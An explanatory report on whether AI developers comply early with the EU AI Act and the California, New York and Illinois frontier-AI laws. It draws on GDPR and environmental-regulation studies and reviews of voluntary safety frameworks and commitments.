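# Anticipatory compliance by AI developers before laws take effect or are enforced

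## Legal dates, and how to tell whether a law caused a change

Anticipatory compliance means doing what a rule requires, because of the rule, before it is binding or before it can be enforced. Economists have studied it mostly in environmental law, where power companies and manufacturers bought cleaner equipment before rules required it. It has been relevant to AI since 2024 because the first laws aimed at developers of the most capable models had long lead times. The European Union published its AI Act in July 2024. The Act's duties for these developers became binding in August 2025 and enforceable a year later. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws, parts of which will not be binding until 2028. Developers have meanwhile signed codes, published safety policies and described their training data, but it is often unclear how much of this they did because of the laws.

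### What counts as anticipatory compliance

The hardest part of identifying anticipatory compliance is showing that a developer acted because of the rule, since developers do many things that a later law happens to require. A company may voluntarily commit to a precaution with no law in mind, to reassure customers or staff, or because its leaders think it sensible. If a legislature later requires the same precaution, the company already complies, but the law did not cause it to do so. California's legislature acknowledged this problem in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced ("frontier") models. The law's findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), state that the major developers had already voluntarily made it an industry practice to have safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models.

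A company may also regulate itself to prevent a law or soften the one that comes. The prospect of law still causes the change, but the company wants less regulation and chooses its own standard. *A signaling motive for self regulation in the shadow of coercion* models one version of this, in which firms that would find regulation especially costly restrain themselves early to show what type of firm they are and so win lenient treatment later. Their conduct may then get worse once regulation arrives, whereas anticipatory compliance should hold steady or improve as the legal date passes.

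Ordinary compliance is easier to distinguish. A developer that completes its paperwork only after an authority gains the power to fine it is complying in the ordinary way, and its conduct provides little evidence about the period before the authority had that power.

Some early reactions to a law are not compliance. Hendricks, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipatory Effects around Proposed Regulation*, studied banks facing Basel III, a set of international banking rules. Before adoption, the affected banks lobbied against the rules and changed their business models so that less of the proposal would apply to them.

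### The AI Act and general-purpose models

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its requirements for most AI systems depend on the risk of the use, and it bans some uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Under the legal definition given in *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025), such a model is trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale and is general enough to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. In practice, regulators start from computing power. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

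The duties fall on the "provider", meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be based anywhere. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the content used in training. All except some open-source providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to businesses that build on the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's label for large-scale risks from the most capable models, must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the first threshold.

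The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises all these providers. Providers can show compliance by following the code of practice, a voluntary EU document published in July 2025, or by other means that they must justify to the Commission.

### The dates a law passes through

Lawyers distinguish several dates that are often treated as one in everyday speech. A law is adopted when the legislature settles its text, though in an American state the governor's signature usually completes adoption. The text becomes part of the law when it enters into force. The date of application is the day a duty starts to bind. Enforcement starts on the day an authority may investigate and penalise breaches, and any time between application and enforcement is an unenforced period. Many laws also set a later deadline for products already on sale.

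For the AI Act, all of these moments fall on different days. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, it entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, when none of its duties yet applied. The general date of application was 2 August 2026. The chapter on general-purpose models applied earlier, on 2 August 2025, and Radel-Cormann traces the earlier date to a recital (an explanatory note in the Act) about the rapid pace of the technology. The article on fines for providers of these models did not apply until August 2026. News reports blur the sequence. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* (2025) uses "enter into force" for August 2025, a year after the Act had legally done so.

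Legislators delay duties for practical reasons. According to Agence Europe, older models got extra time so that suppliers could adapt them. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, because an industry of AI auditors needed time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law has no audit duty. The EU also encourages providers of high-risk AI systems to start complying during the transitional period, in a recital quoted in Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024).

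Legislators can also change the dates. Under the version New York's legislature first passed, the RAISE Act would have taken effect ninety days after becoming law, in March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets the date at 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as aligning the act with California's law. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models.

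Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 was signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). SB 315 takes effect in stages. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 2027, but don't have to publish a safety framework or hire an independent auditor until 2028.

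| Duties | Published or signed | Binding from | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models released on or after 2 August 2025 | 12 July 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models released earlier | 12 July 2024 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025; amended 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
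| Illinois, SB 315: disclosure statements, incident reports | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315: safety frameworks, audits | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |

### Acting early, and obeying a duty nobody can enforce

In the three American states, the attorney general can seek penalties from the day a duty takes effect. Of the rules in the table, only the EU's had a period without enforcement, which lasted a year. During that year, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the duties applied to new models but the AI Office could not enforce them. The office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever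 is higher.

Anticipatory compliance includes complying before a law applies and complying after it applies but before it is enforced. Before the law applies, a developer has no duty to comply and may stop complying at any time. Once it applies, a developer that does nothing is in breach, even if the law is not yet enforced. The Commission softened this for signatories of the code of practice, saying that in the first year the AI Office would treat those that had not fully implemented the code as acting in good faith.

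Action before a duty takes effect may reflect only lead time, since a company that means to comply on the first day has to start work earlier. Lead time doesn't explain compliance well when the duty already applies but can't yet be enforced. A company that complies during that period may give some weight to the legal duty itself, fear for its reputation, or be preparing for the date when the regulator's powers begin. Preparing for that date is reasonable under the AI Act, because providers must keep technical documentation up to date throughout a model's life and hand it over on request. A company that released a model in October 2025 with no documentation could have faced a demand for it ten months later, long after the training run had finished.

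Whether a provider complied early can depend on when it released the model as well as on when it acted. A training-data summary that a provider published in September 2026 was ordinary compliance for a model released that summer, but almost a year ahead of the deadline for a model released in spring 2025.

### Three tests of causation

Judging whether a law caused a change requires comparing what developers did with the baseline, which is what they would have done if the law had not existed. Nobody can observe the baseline, so the tests below estimate it indirectly.

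The timing test is whether conduct changes near a legal date. For example, Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans.

Lee and Alm, in *The Clean Air Act Amendments and Firm Investment in Pollution Abatement Equipment*, show what a timing test can reveal with good data. They tracked spending on pollution-control equipment in 62 American manufacturing industries from 1988 to 1994, before and after the new clean-air law of November 1990. They estimated how likely the law seemed at each point from the activities and preferences of a key congressional subcommittee. Investment rose with the likelihood of passage before the law was enacted. Enforcement had a statistically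 significant effect only after enactment, when a ten percent increase in inspections was associated with roughly ten percent more investment.

Companies may react to a law so early that little changes on the legal date itself. *Follow the Pipeline* (Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira, 2024) tracked 43,000 rules proposed by American federal agencies and found that the average proposal spent two years in preparation and that only two-thirds became final. An earlier version of the paper reports that exposed firms were already changing their spending while rules were being prepared, though partly by lobbying more and investing less. A sharp change just before a legal date can also be a sign of avoidance rather than early compliance. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) found that sales of freight trucks jumped just before new emission standards and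 slumped afterwards, because buyers wanted trucks that the standards did not cover.

The content test is whether a company's conduct follows the wording of the rule. One example would be a framework that covers the ten topics listed in SB 53 one by one, including the risks from a company's internal use of its own models. The test works better the more arbitrary the requirement is, because a company is unlikely to choose odd wording or an unusual deadline by itself. It works badly where lawmakers copied the industry. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. New York's legislature repeated California's finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. A match between a company's policy and a statute may therefore mean that the policy influenced the statute, so the useful evidence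 is what the company added after the statute's text was known.

One way to test whether a law caused a change is to see whether the firms it covers behave differently from those it doesn't. For example, SB 53 requires a safety framework only from developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. It would be evidence of the law's influence if firms just above the revenue threshold published frameworks and firms just below it did not.

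The best model for this test is a study of American power plants. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* (Clay, Jha and colleagues, 2021) compares coal-fired plants built before and after the Clean Air Act of 1963, which was minimally enforced but signalled that stricter rules would follow. Those rules came in 1970 and were toughest in "nonattainment" areas, where the air fell short of federal standards. Nonattainment status cut productivity by 20 percent at plants built before 1963 and had no effect on plants built later. The researchers interpret this as evidence that utilities built the later plants with regulation in mind.

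Such a comparison is harder in AI because there are few frontier developers, and the laws cover the largest, which might have behaved differently anyway. There is also no unaffected group elsewhere in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together form a de facto national standard, because developers operate their models nationwide. The AI Act does allow a comparison within a single company, between models released before 2 August 2025 and models released after it. If a provider publishes training-data summaries for its new models but not its old ones, the legal deadline is a likely explanation.

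### Why a document is weaker evidence than a practice

Most of the early conduct that outsiders can see consists of documents. SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, but outsiders can see only the publishing. A company can write down what it already does and change nothing else. Anthropic presented its framework as a response to the law's requirement, which is good evidence that SB 53 caused the document but much weaker evidence that the company changed how it tested or secured its models. The environmental studies offer stronger evidence of changed behavior because they measured equipment purchases and plant productivity, which cost money to change. The nearest equivalents in AI would be a delayed release, longer testing before launch or new spending on security.

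A company can meet a duty to publish a document, such as the training-data summary, by publishing an adequate one, but when the document is supposed to describe safety work, readers need some way to check the description. The state laws help a little by forbidding materially false statements about a company's compliance with its own framework, but only once they take effect. But they also let companies redact trade secrets and security details, and they keep incident reports out of public records. Illinois goes further by requiring, from 2028, that an independent auditor with access to unredacted material report whether a large developer has substantially complied and assess its internal controls in detail. Until then, outsiders will have to judge practice largely from what companies choose to publish and what their employees disclose.

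## Why a company would obey a rule early, and what happened before the GDPR

A company that complies early pays for something the law doesn't yet require, and may never require if the legislature amends or repeals it. Economists and legal scholars have proposed several reasons to comply early. Some should lead companies to comply as soon as a law passes and others only as the deadline approaches, so the timing of compliance is evidence about the motive. The best-documented case in technology is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, adopted in April 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018.

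### The motives

The simplest motive for complying early is to spread out the cost of preparation. A company with two years to prepare can fit the work into its normal cycle of hiring and product releases, while one with two months has to pay for consultants and overtime. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, note that economic theory expects firms to look ahead when they invest in physical capital or enter new markets. Power plants are therefore a good place to find early compliance, since pollution controls are cheaper to design into a plant than to add later. Similarly, an AI developer can easily record the sources of its training data while assembling it, but may struggle to reconstruct them afterwards. The motive is much weaker when a rule only requires a document that a lawyer can write in a week.

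A company may also hope for leniency. In their 1992 theory of responsive regulation, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that regulators do best to start with persuasion and reserve penalties for firms that resist, which gives firms a reason to look cooperative from the start. European privacy regulators often work this way. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of the economic literature on the GDPR, describes data on thousands of actions by the British authority, which used fines sparingly. Authorities can instead warn a company or require a compliance plan. The AI Office has made an unusually explicit offer of leniency by promising to treat signatories of the code of practice as acting in good faith. But a company can earn leniency through visible effort without complying fully.

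A company's customers can require it to comply before a law applies. The GDPR requires companies to use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees about personal data, and to bind them by contract, so customers had good reason to ask suppliers for new terms months before it applied in May 2018. There is some evidence that customers chose suppliers with the law in mind. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2020) found that in the week after the GDPR applied, websites were more likely to drop small technology suppliers than large ones, and concentration in that market rose by 17 percent. The paper suggests that business partners may favour large suppliers because they comply better, though a better product would have the same effect. The AI Act creates similar pressure by entitling businesses that build on a general-purpose model to information from its provider.

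For an international company, running one standard everywhere may cost less than running several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the resulting export of EU rules the "Brussels effect". Johnson reports that some companies extended their GDPR measures to customers worldwide, and that foreign firms serving Europeans sometimes complied better than European ones, perhaps because the fines depend on global revenue. The Brussels effect explains the spread of compliance better than its timing. It affects timing mainly when a product takes a long time to build. A developer that trains one model for the whole world has reason to plan it around the strictest rule that will apply by its release.

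Richard McAdams, another legal scholar, argues in his 2015 book *The Expressive Powers of Law* that a law can change behaviour even without sanctions. When companies would rather do what their competitors do, a published legal text gives them a focal point, an obvious standard to converge on. People also learn from a law's passage what the public disapproves of or what legislators consider dangerous. If companies respond to that information, they should change soon after adoption, when they learn it. If they are coordinating with competitors, they should change around the date the text makes prominent, usually the deadline.

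Companies may also restrain themselves to prevent stricter rules. In the model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, consumers must spend resources to organise and demand regulation, so firms can discourage them by voluntarily giving them part of what they want. The three economists tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led firms to cut their releases. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports supporting experiments in which relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking tougher environmental rules, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. This strategy works mostly before a law passes, though afterwards a company can still hope to soften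 the guidance or prevent a stricter successor.

### When early compliance pays

Most of these motives fit into one comparison. Let K_early be the one-off cost of preparing in good time, c the monthly running cost of complying, B the monthly benefit (such as customers won or goodwill with the regulator) and m the number of months until the rule applies. A company that complies now pays K_early + (c − B) × m by the time the rule applies, whether or not the rule arrives. A company that waits pays K_late, the cost of rushed work and any disruption or penalties, but only if the rule applies on time. If p is the probability of that, the expected cost of waiting is p × K_late. Complying early therefore pays when

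p > (K_early + (c − B) × m) / K_late

Suppose, for illustration, that preparing in good time costs €2 million and preparing late costs €3 million, and that compliance costs €0.1 million a month and brings in €0.05 million a month.

| Months until the rule applies | Cost of complying now | Complying now pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | €3.2 million | 1.07 (so never) |
| 12 | €2.6 million | 0.87 |
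| 6 | €2.3 million | 0.77 |
| 3 | €2.15 million | 0.72 |

The threshold falls as the deadline approaches because starting later means fewer months of running costs. A company that puts the probability at 0.8 will start eight months before the deadline, and one that puts it at 0.9 will start fourteen months before. With these costs, no company would start more than twenty months ahead, even if it were certain that the rule would apply on time. The first prediction is therefore that companies will cluster their start dates near the deadline.

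The second prediction is that talk of postponement will stop preparation, even if the legislature never postpones anything. Suppose that nine months before the deadline, rumours of a delay reduce a company's estimate of the probability that the deadline will hold from 0.8 to 0.6. The company would have started preparing a month later. At 0.6, it has no reason to start at any point before the deadline, because the threshold for starting never falls below 0.67.

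The benefit B also distinguishes anticipatory compliance from the baseline. If B were €0.3 million a month instead of €0.05 million, twelve months of compliance would more than repay the cost of preparation. The company would then comply even if it thought the rule had no chance of applying, so the law would not be the cause of its compliance.

The formula compares complying now with waiting until the deadline, but a company can also wait a month and reconsider. That option makes bunching more likely, because waiting saves running costs and may bring news of a delay. The main reason not to keep waiting is that orderly preparation eventually becomes impossible. The formula also treats a postponed rule as costing nothing, although the company will probably have to comply later. Finally, it assumes that the company knows what compliance requires. Johnson and colleagues give two examples of how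 unclear this was under the GDPR. It was November 2018 before European regulators explained when a foreign website counts as targeting Europeans, and 2019 before they made clear that consent was the most appropriate legal basis for the data processing behind online advertising. A company that finished its preparations in 2017 could have relied on the wrong legal basis.

The formula does not show that K_late depends on the chance of enforcement. A company that expects no inspection may regard the cost of being late as close to zero. The formula also treats compliance as a single act, although most laws require several things with very different costs. A website's privacy policy costs something to write but almost nothing to keep. Removing advertising trackers takes little work but may lose revenue every month, so c is high and the website has a strong reason to wait until the last day.

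### What websites changed before the deadline

Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018), in *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, tracked the 500 most popular websites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, 6,759 sites in all. They scanned the sites roughly monthly from January to October 2018, with extra scans in May, and used the Internet Archive to recover privacy policies going back to March 2016.

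Most of the change came very late. Half of the privacy policies changed in the month before the deadline of 25 May 2018, while more than 60 percent had not changed in 2016 or 2017. The share of sites with a privacy policy rose from 79.6 percent in January to 84.5 percent just after the deadline, and the share with a notice about cookies (small files that let a site recognise a visitor) rose from 46.1 to 62.1 percent. Each share then grew by only about one percentage point between June and November. In the weeks after the deadline, 118 sites updated policies they had not changed since early 2016.

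This pattern fits the first prediction and counts against the idea that companies were responding to what they learned when the law passed two years earlier. The average policy had already grown from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018, before jumping to 3,603 by late May. But policies might have grown without the law, and the archive covered only part of the sample.

The wording of the policies is better evidence that the law was the cause. Between January and May, the share of policies mentioning "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data, rose from 7 to 19.2 percent. Few website owners would have chosen that phrase on their own. The share of sites using encrypted connections by default also rose, from 59.9 percent in December 2017 to 80.2 percent the following November, but this was part of a longer trend, with only a modest extra increase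 around the deadline. Comparing only those two dates could have led a researcher to credit the GDPR with the entire rise.

How websites handled visitors' data changed much less. Degeling and colleagues found an average of 3.5 third-party tracking services per site in January and no significant change by June. Only 37 sites started asking for explicit consent before tracking anyone.

Johnson and colleagues did find that websites used fewer outside technology companies, such as advertising and audience-measurement firms, after the deadline. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites fourteen times between 23 May and early December 2018, connecting through France so that the sites would treat them as European visitors. The average number of these companies per site fell from 14.5 just before the deadline to 12.4 a week after it, a drop of 15 percent. About three quarters of the fall came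 between the scans of 23–24 May and 25–28 May. They conclude that most publishers waited until the last minute. The two studies' results may differ because Degeling and colleagues counted a narrower set of services and compared months rather than days, so growth in tracking during the spring could have hidden a brief fall.

*The Unwanted Sharing Economy* (2018) reports similar timing for "cookie syncing", in which tracking companies match their records of the same person. The number of direct syncing links between companies fell by about half, with the sharpest drop around 25 May and a slower decline afterwards. But *Beyond the Front Page* (2020) cites a study by Sørensen and a co-author which found that cookie use declined, but not necessarily because of the GDPR. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) examined phone apps in the UK version of Google's app store and found about as many trackers in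 the average app after the law as before. Fifteen percent of apps still contained more than ten.

Companies also prepared in ways that outsiders could not detect by scanning their websites. Johnson cites a survey-based estimate from 2017 that put compliance spending by the world's 500 largest companies at $7.8 billion. He also describes a study of European hospitals in which the more data-dependent ones had lower operating revenue during the two-year transition, which could reflect the cost of preparing. Even so, most firms in a 2018 survey said they were not compliant at the deadline, which suggests that many companies started preparing early but few finished before the deadline.

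The GDPR can't test the second prediction, because the EU kept to its date.

### Whether the changes lasted

Degeling and colleagues found only ten sites that removed a privacy policy between May and October 2018, mostly because of a redesign. Websites had also cut their use of outside vendors, but by the end of 2018 the average website was using as many as before the deadline.

Johnson and colleagues explain part of this rebound with a model in which a website's owner weighs the extra revenue from outside vendors against the expected fine. The expected fine is 4 percent of revenue (the GDPR's maximum for large companies) multiplied by the owner's estimate of the chance of being caught, so an estimate of one in ten makes it 0.4 percent of revenue. As the estimate falls towards zero, the owner goes back to using more vendors. The economists suggest that fear of enforcement peaked around 25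 May and faded when no fines came. According to Johnson, regulators didn't fine this industry until the end of 2020. He also cites research in which ads sold for about twice as much when they carried an identifier that followed the user across sites, so strict compliance could cost some websites more than the maximum fine.

Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Johnson and colleagues used a 2008 official survey of companies that handle personal data to rank national regulators by strictness, with Germany and Sweden at the top and Bulgaria and Greece at the bottom. Websites whose visitors came from countries with stricter regulators kept more of their cuts through 2018. Industry growth is the other part of the explanation. Websites' use of outside companies had risen steadily for two decades as vendors developed new services, so a return to the old level does not prove that the law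 had stopped working.

Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, try to separate the law's effect from that growth. They followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the GDPR with a control group outside the EU. Trackers increased in both groups, from 16.6 to 22.8 per site among the EU publishers and from 9.3 to 19.4 in the control group. Had the EU publishers added as many trackers as the control group, they would have reached 26.7 per site. The difference is the estimated effect of the GDPR, a reduction of about four trackers per site, or 15 percent.

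On this evidence, the law slowed the growth of tracking for at least a year and a half, though the estimate depends heavily on the control group. The two groups started far apart, and the comparison assumes they would have added the same number of trackers without the law. The control publishers also got a tenth of their traffic from the EU and had to respect the GDPR for those visitors. The confidence interval is also wide, from less than one tracker to seven.

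The deepest lasting change came well after the deadline. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare domestic firms in the EU with similar firms in the United States. Two years after the GDPR applied, the European firms stored 26 percent less data than the American ones and did 15 percent less computing. The result held without firms that used web services, so cookie notices alone don't explain it. Johnson notes that the gap grew over time. Companies need longer to work out which data they can do without than to post a new policy, and these firms seem to have done much of that work once the law was binding.

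### How early compliance distorts estimates of a law's effect

All these studies compare conduct before some date with conduct after it, so early compliance can make a law's measured effect too small. Suppose a law leads websites to cut their trackers from 20 to 15, and they remove two of those five before the deadline. A researcher who starts measuring just before the deadline will see a fall from 18 to 15 and report an effect of three instead of five.

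Malani and Reif set this out formally. In their model the outcome in year t depends on whether the law is in force that year and on what people then expect about later years:

y_t = λ₀d_t + λ₁E_t[d_{t+1}] + λ₂E_t[d_{t+2}] + … + e_t

Here d is 1 in a year when the law is in force and 0 otherwise, E_t marks an expectation held in year t, the λs measure how strongly people react, and e_t covers everything else. A conventional study keeps only the first term. If people react early and in the direction the law intends, such a study misses the change before the law and underestimates the change afterwards, because its starting point already contains part of the effect.

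The economists studied American state laws that capped punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish wrongdoing. The caps reduced doctors' exposure to lawsuits, and the supply of doctors rose in states that adopted them. The economists estimate an increase of 1.1 percent if they ignore anticipation. If they account for it, they estimate an increase of 1.5 to 2.6 percent after adoption, plus 0.9 to 1.9 percent in each of the two years before.

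The larger figures are valid only if the early rise was anticipation. States might instead have adopted caps because the supply of doctors was already changing, or for some reason connected with that change, and Malani and Reif say they have no test that sharply separates the two explanations. They argue for anticipation because newspapers discussed the reforms years ahead and doctors had a reason to move early. It is similarly unclear whether AI developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them because they anticipated the law.

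Anticipating a law can also lead people to act against its purpose. Malani and Reif cite landowners who killed endangered animals on their land before a law could restrict building there. A study that used the depleted population as its baseline would overstate the law's benefits.

Researchers usually make a "no-anticipation assumption", which holds that a policy has no effect before it starts. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation* that this seems true by definition, since causes come before their effects. With a law like the GDPR, however, it is unclear which event counts as the cause. Its adoption in April 2016 could affect conduct in 2017, while its application in May 2018 could not. Johnson observes that most GDPR studies use the later date, and that early compliance may shrink their estimates.

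How much this matters depends on what a researcher measures. Johnson and colleagues have only one scan from before the deadline, so their estimate misses any vendors that websites had dropped by 23 May. The omission is probably small, because other data show vendor use flat or slightly rising until then. The same starting date would have badly distorted a study of privacy policies, because many of the websites that rewrote theirs in the preceding month would have seemed not to respond to the law.

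## Safety frameworks before any law required them

When California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, twelve AI companies had already published safety frameworks, and the oldest was two years old. The baseline for judging the effects of SB 53 and its successors therefore includes much of what the leading developers had written by then. It also includes whether they would have kept their frameworks, strengthened them or let them lapse if no legislature had acted, which is harder to estimate. The best evidence is how companies treated their voluntary promises between 2023 and 2026.

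### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

The idea for these frameworks came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the concept to 2023 and the first policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to September of that year. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

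In most frameworks, the company promises to have certain protections in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability. The company first chooses which risks to track, typically that a model could help with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control. For each risk it sets a threshold, such as a model being able to give significant help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. It then runs evaluations to test how close a model is to the threshold. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and security against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The frameworks also set out who decides whether to release a model and who checks that decision. Some companies also promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

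Governments turned these company policies into an international pledge at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those without a framework promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies agreed to define what level of risk they considered intolerable and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below that level. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the commitments drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had.

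Four more companies later signed the Seoul commitments, and twelve of the twenty signatories eventually published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. In its 2025 review of the commitments, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* also counts eight signatories that broke the promise.

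### What the frameworks committed companies to

The most detailed study of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI developers manage risk. It scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored zero on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 percent on one it met to the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

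Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 percent and a median of 18 percent. The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best score achieved on each criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
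| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from banks and airlines, yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Even the highest scores in risk analysis are low, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods. No company scored as high as 25 percent on defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it would accept.

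The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers describe as aspirational. SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third. A larger limitation is that the study measured written commitments, not conduct. A company could therefore score well on impressive promises that it ignored, or badly despite careful internal practices because its public document was short. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card (a public document on a model's properties and test results).

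Some of the written commitments also became weaker. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, and both revisions lowered some scores. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Its draft had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, a month after Grok 4's release, left the thresholds out. Google DeepMind had given a numerical example of how much a model would have to speed up AI research, but replaced it with a vaguer phrase. It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model added relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

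Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may change its public wording without changing its practice, or may have learned that an earlier commitment was badly designed. Neither company explained its changes well enough for outsiders to tell whether either explanation applies. Two revisions do not establish a trend, but they make it unsafe to assume that frameworks would have stayed the same without a law.

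### How much the EU code added

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined how far the EU's code of practice went beyond what companies were already doing. They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for precedents for the safety and security measures in the code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

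Most of the draft's measures were therefore familiar to the industry, and a company would have found it hard to argue that they were unworkable. But even when five companies had a precedent for a measure, most of the more than a dozen companies in the industry might not. A relevant passage may also commit a company to less than the measure requires, and the researchers say that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance. The code probably added most by asking each company for the whole set of measures, when most had adopted only some. SaferAI's scores support this, since the best practices were spread across the industry and no company had them all.

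However, the comparison doesn't provide a clean baseline. By July 2025 the AI Act had been law for almost a year and companies had seen several drafts of the code, so some of the precedents may have been early responses to the EU's rules.

### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

Older pledges allow a rough check on whether companies do what they promise. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and looked for evidence in what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024.

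The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. These scores probably understate what the companies did, because they had mostly not promised to publish evidence and had good reason to keep security measures secret. Some of them also developed few models of their own, and Apple had less than six months between signing and the cut-off.

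The figures could also overstate what the pledges achieved, because companies earned points for anything they disclosed, even if the pledge had not prompted it. A high score could mean that a company had promised what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they changed as a result.

The six highest scores belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Laws on frontier AI are aimed at companies of this kind, so if they differ from smaller developers after a law takes effect, the gap may have existed before the law.

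### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

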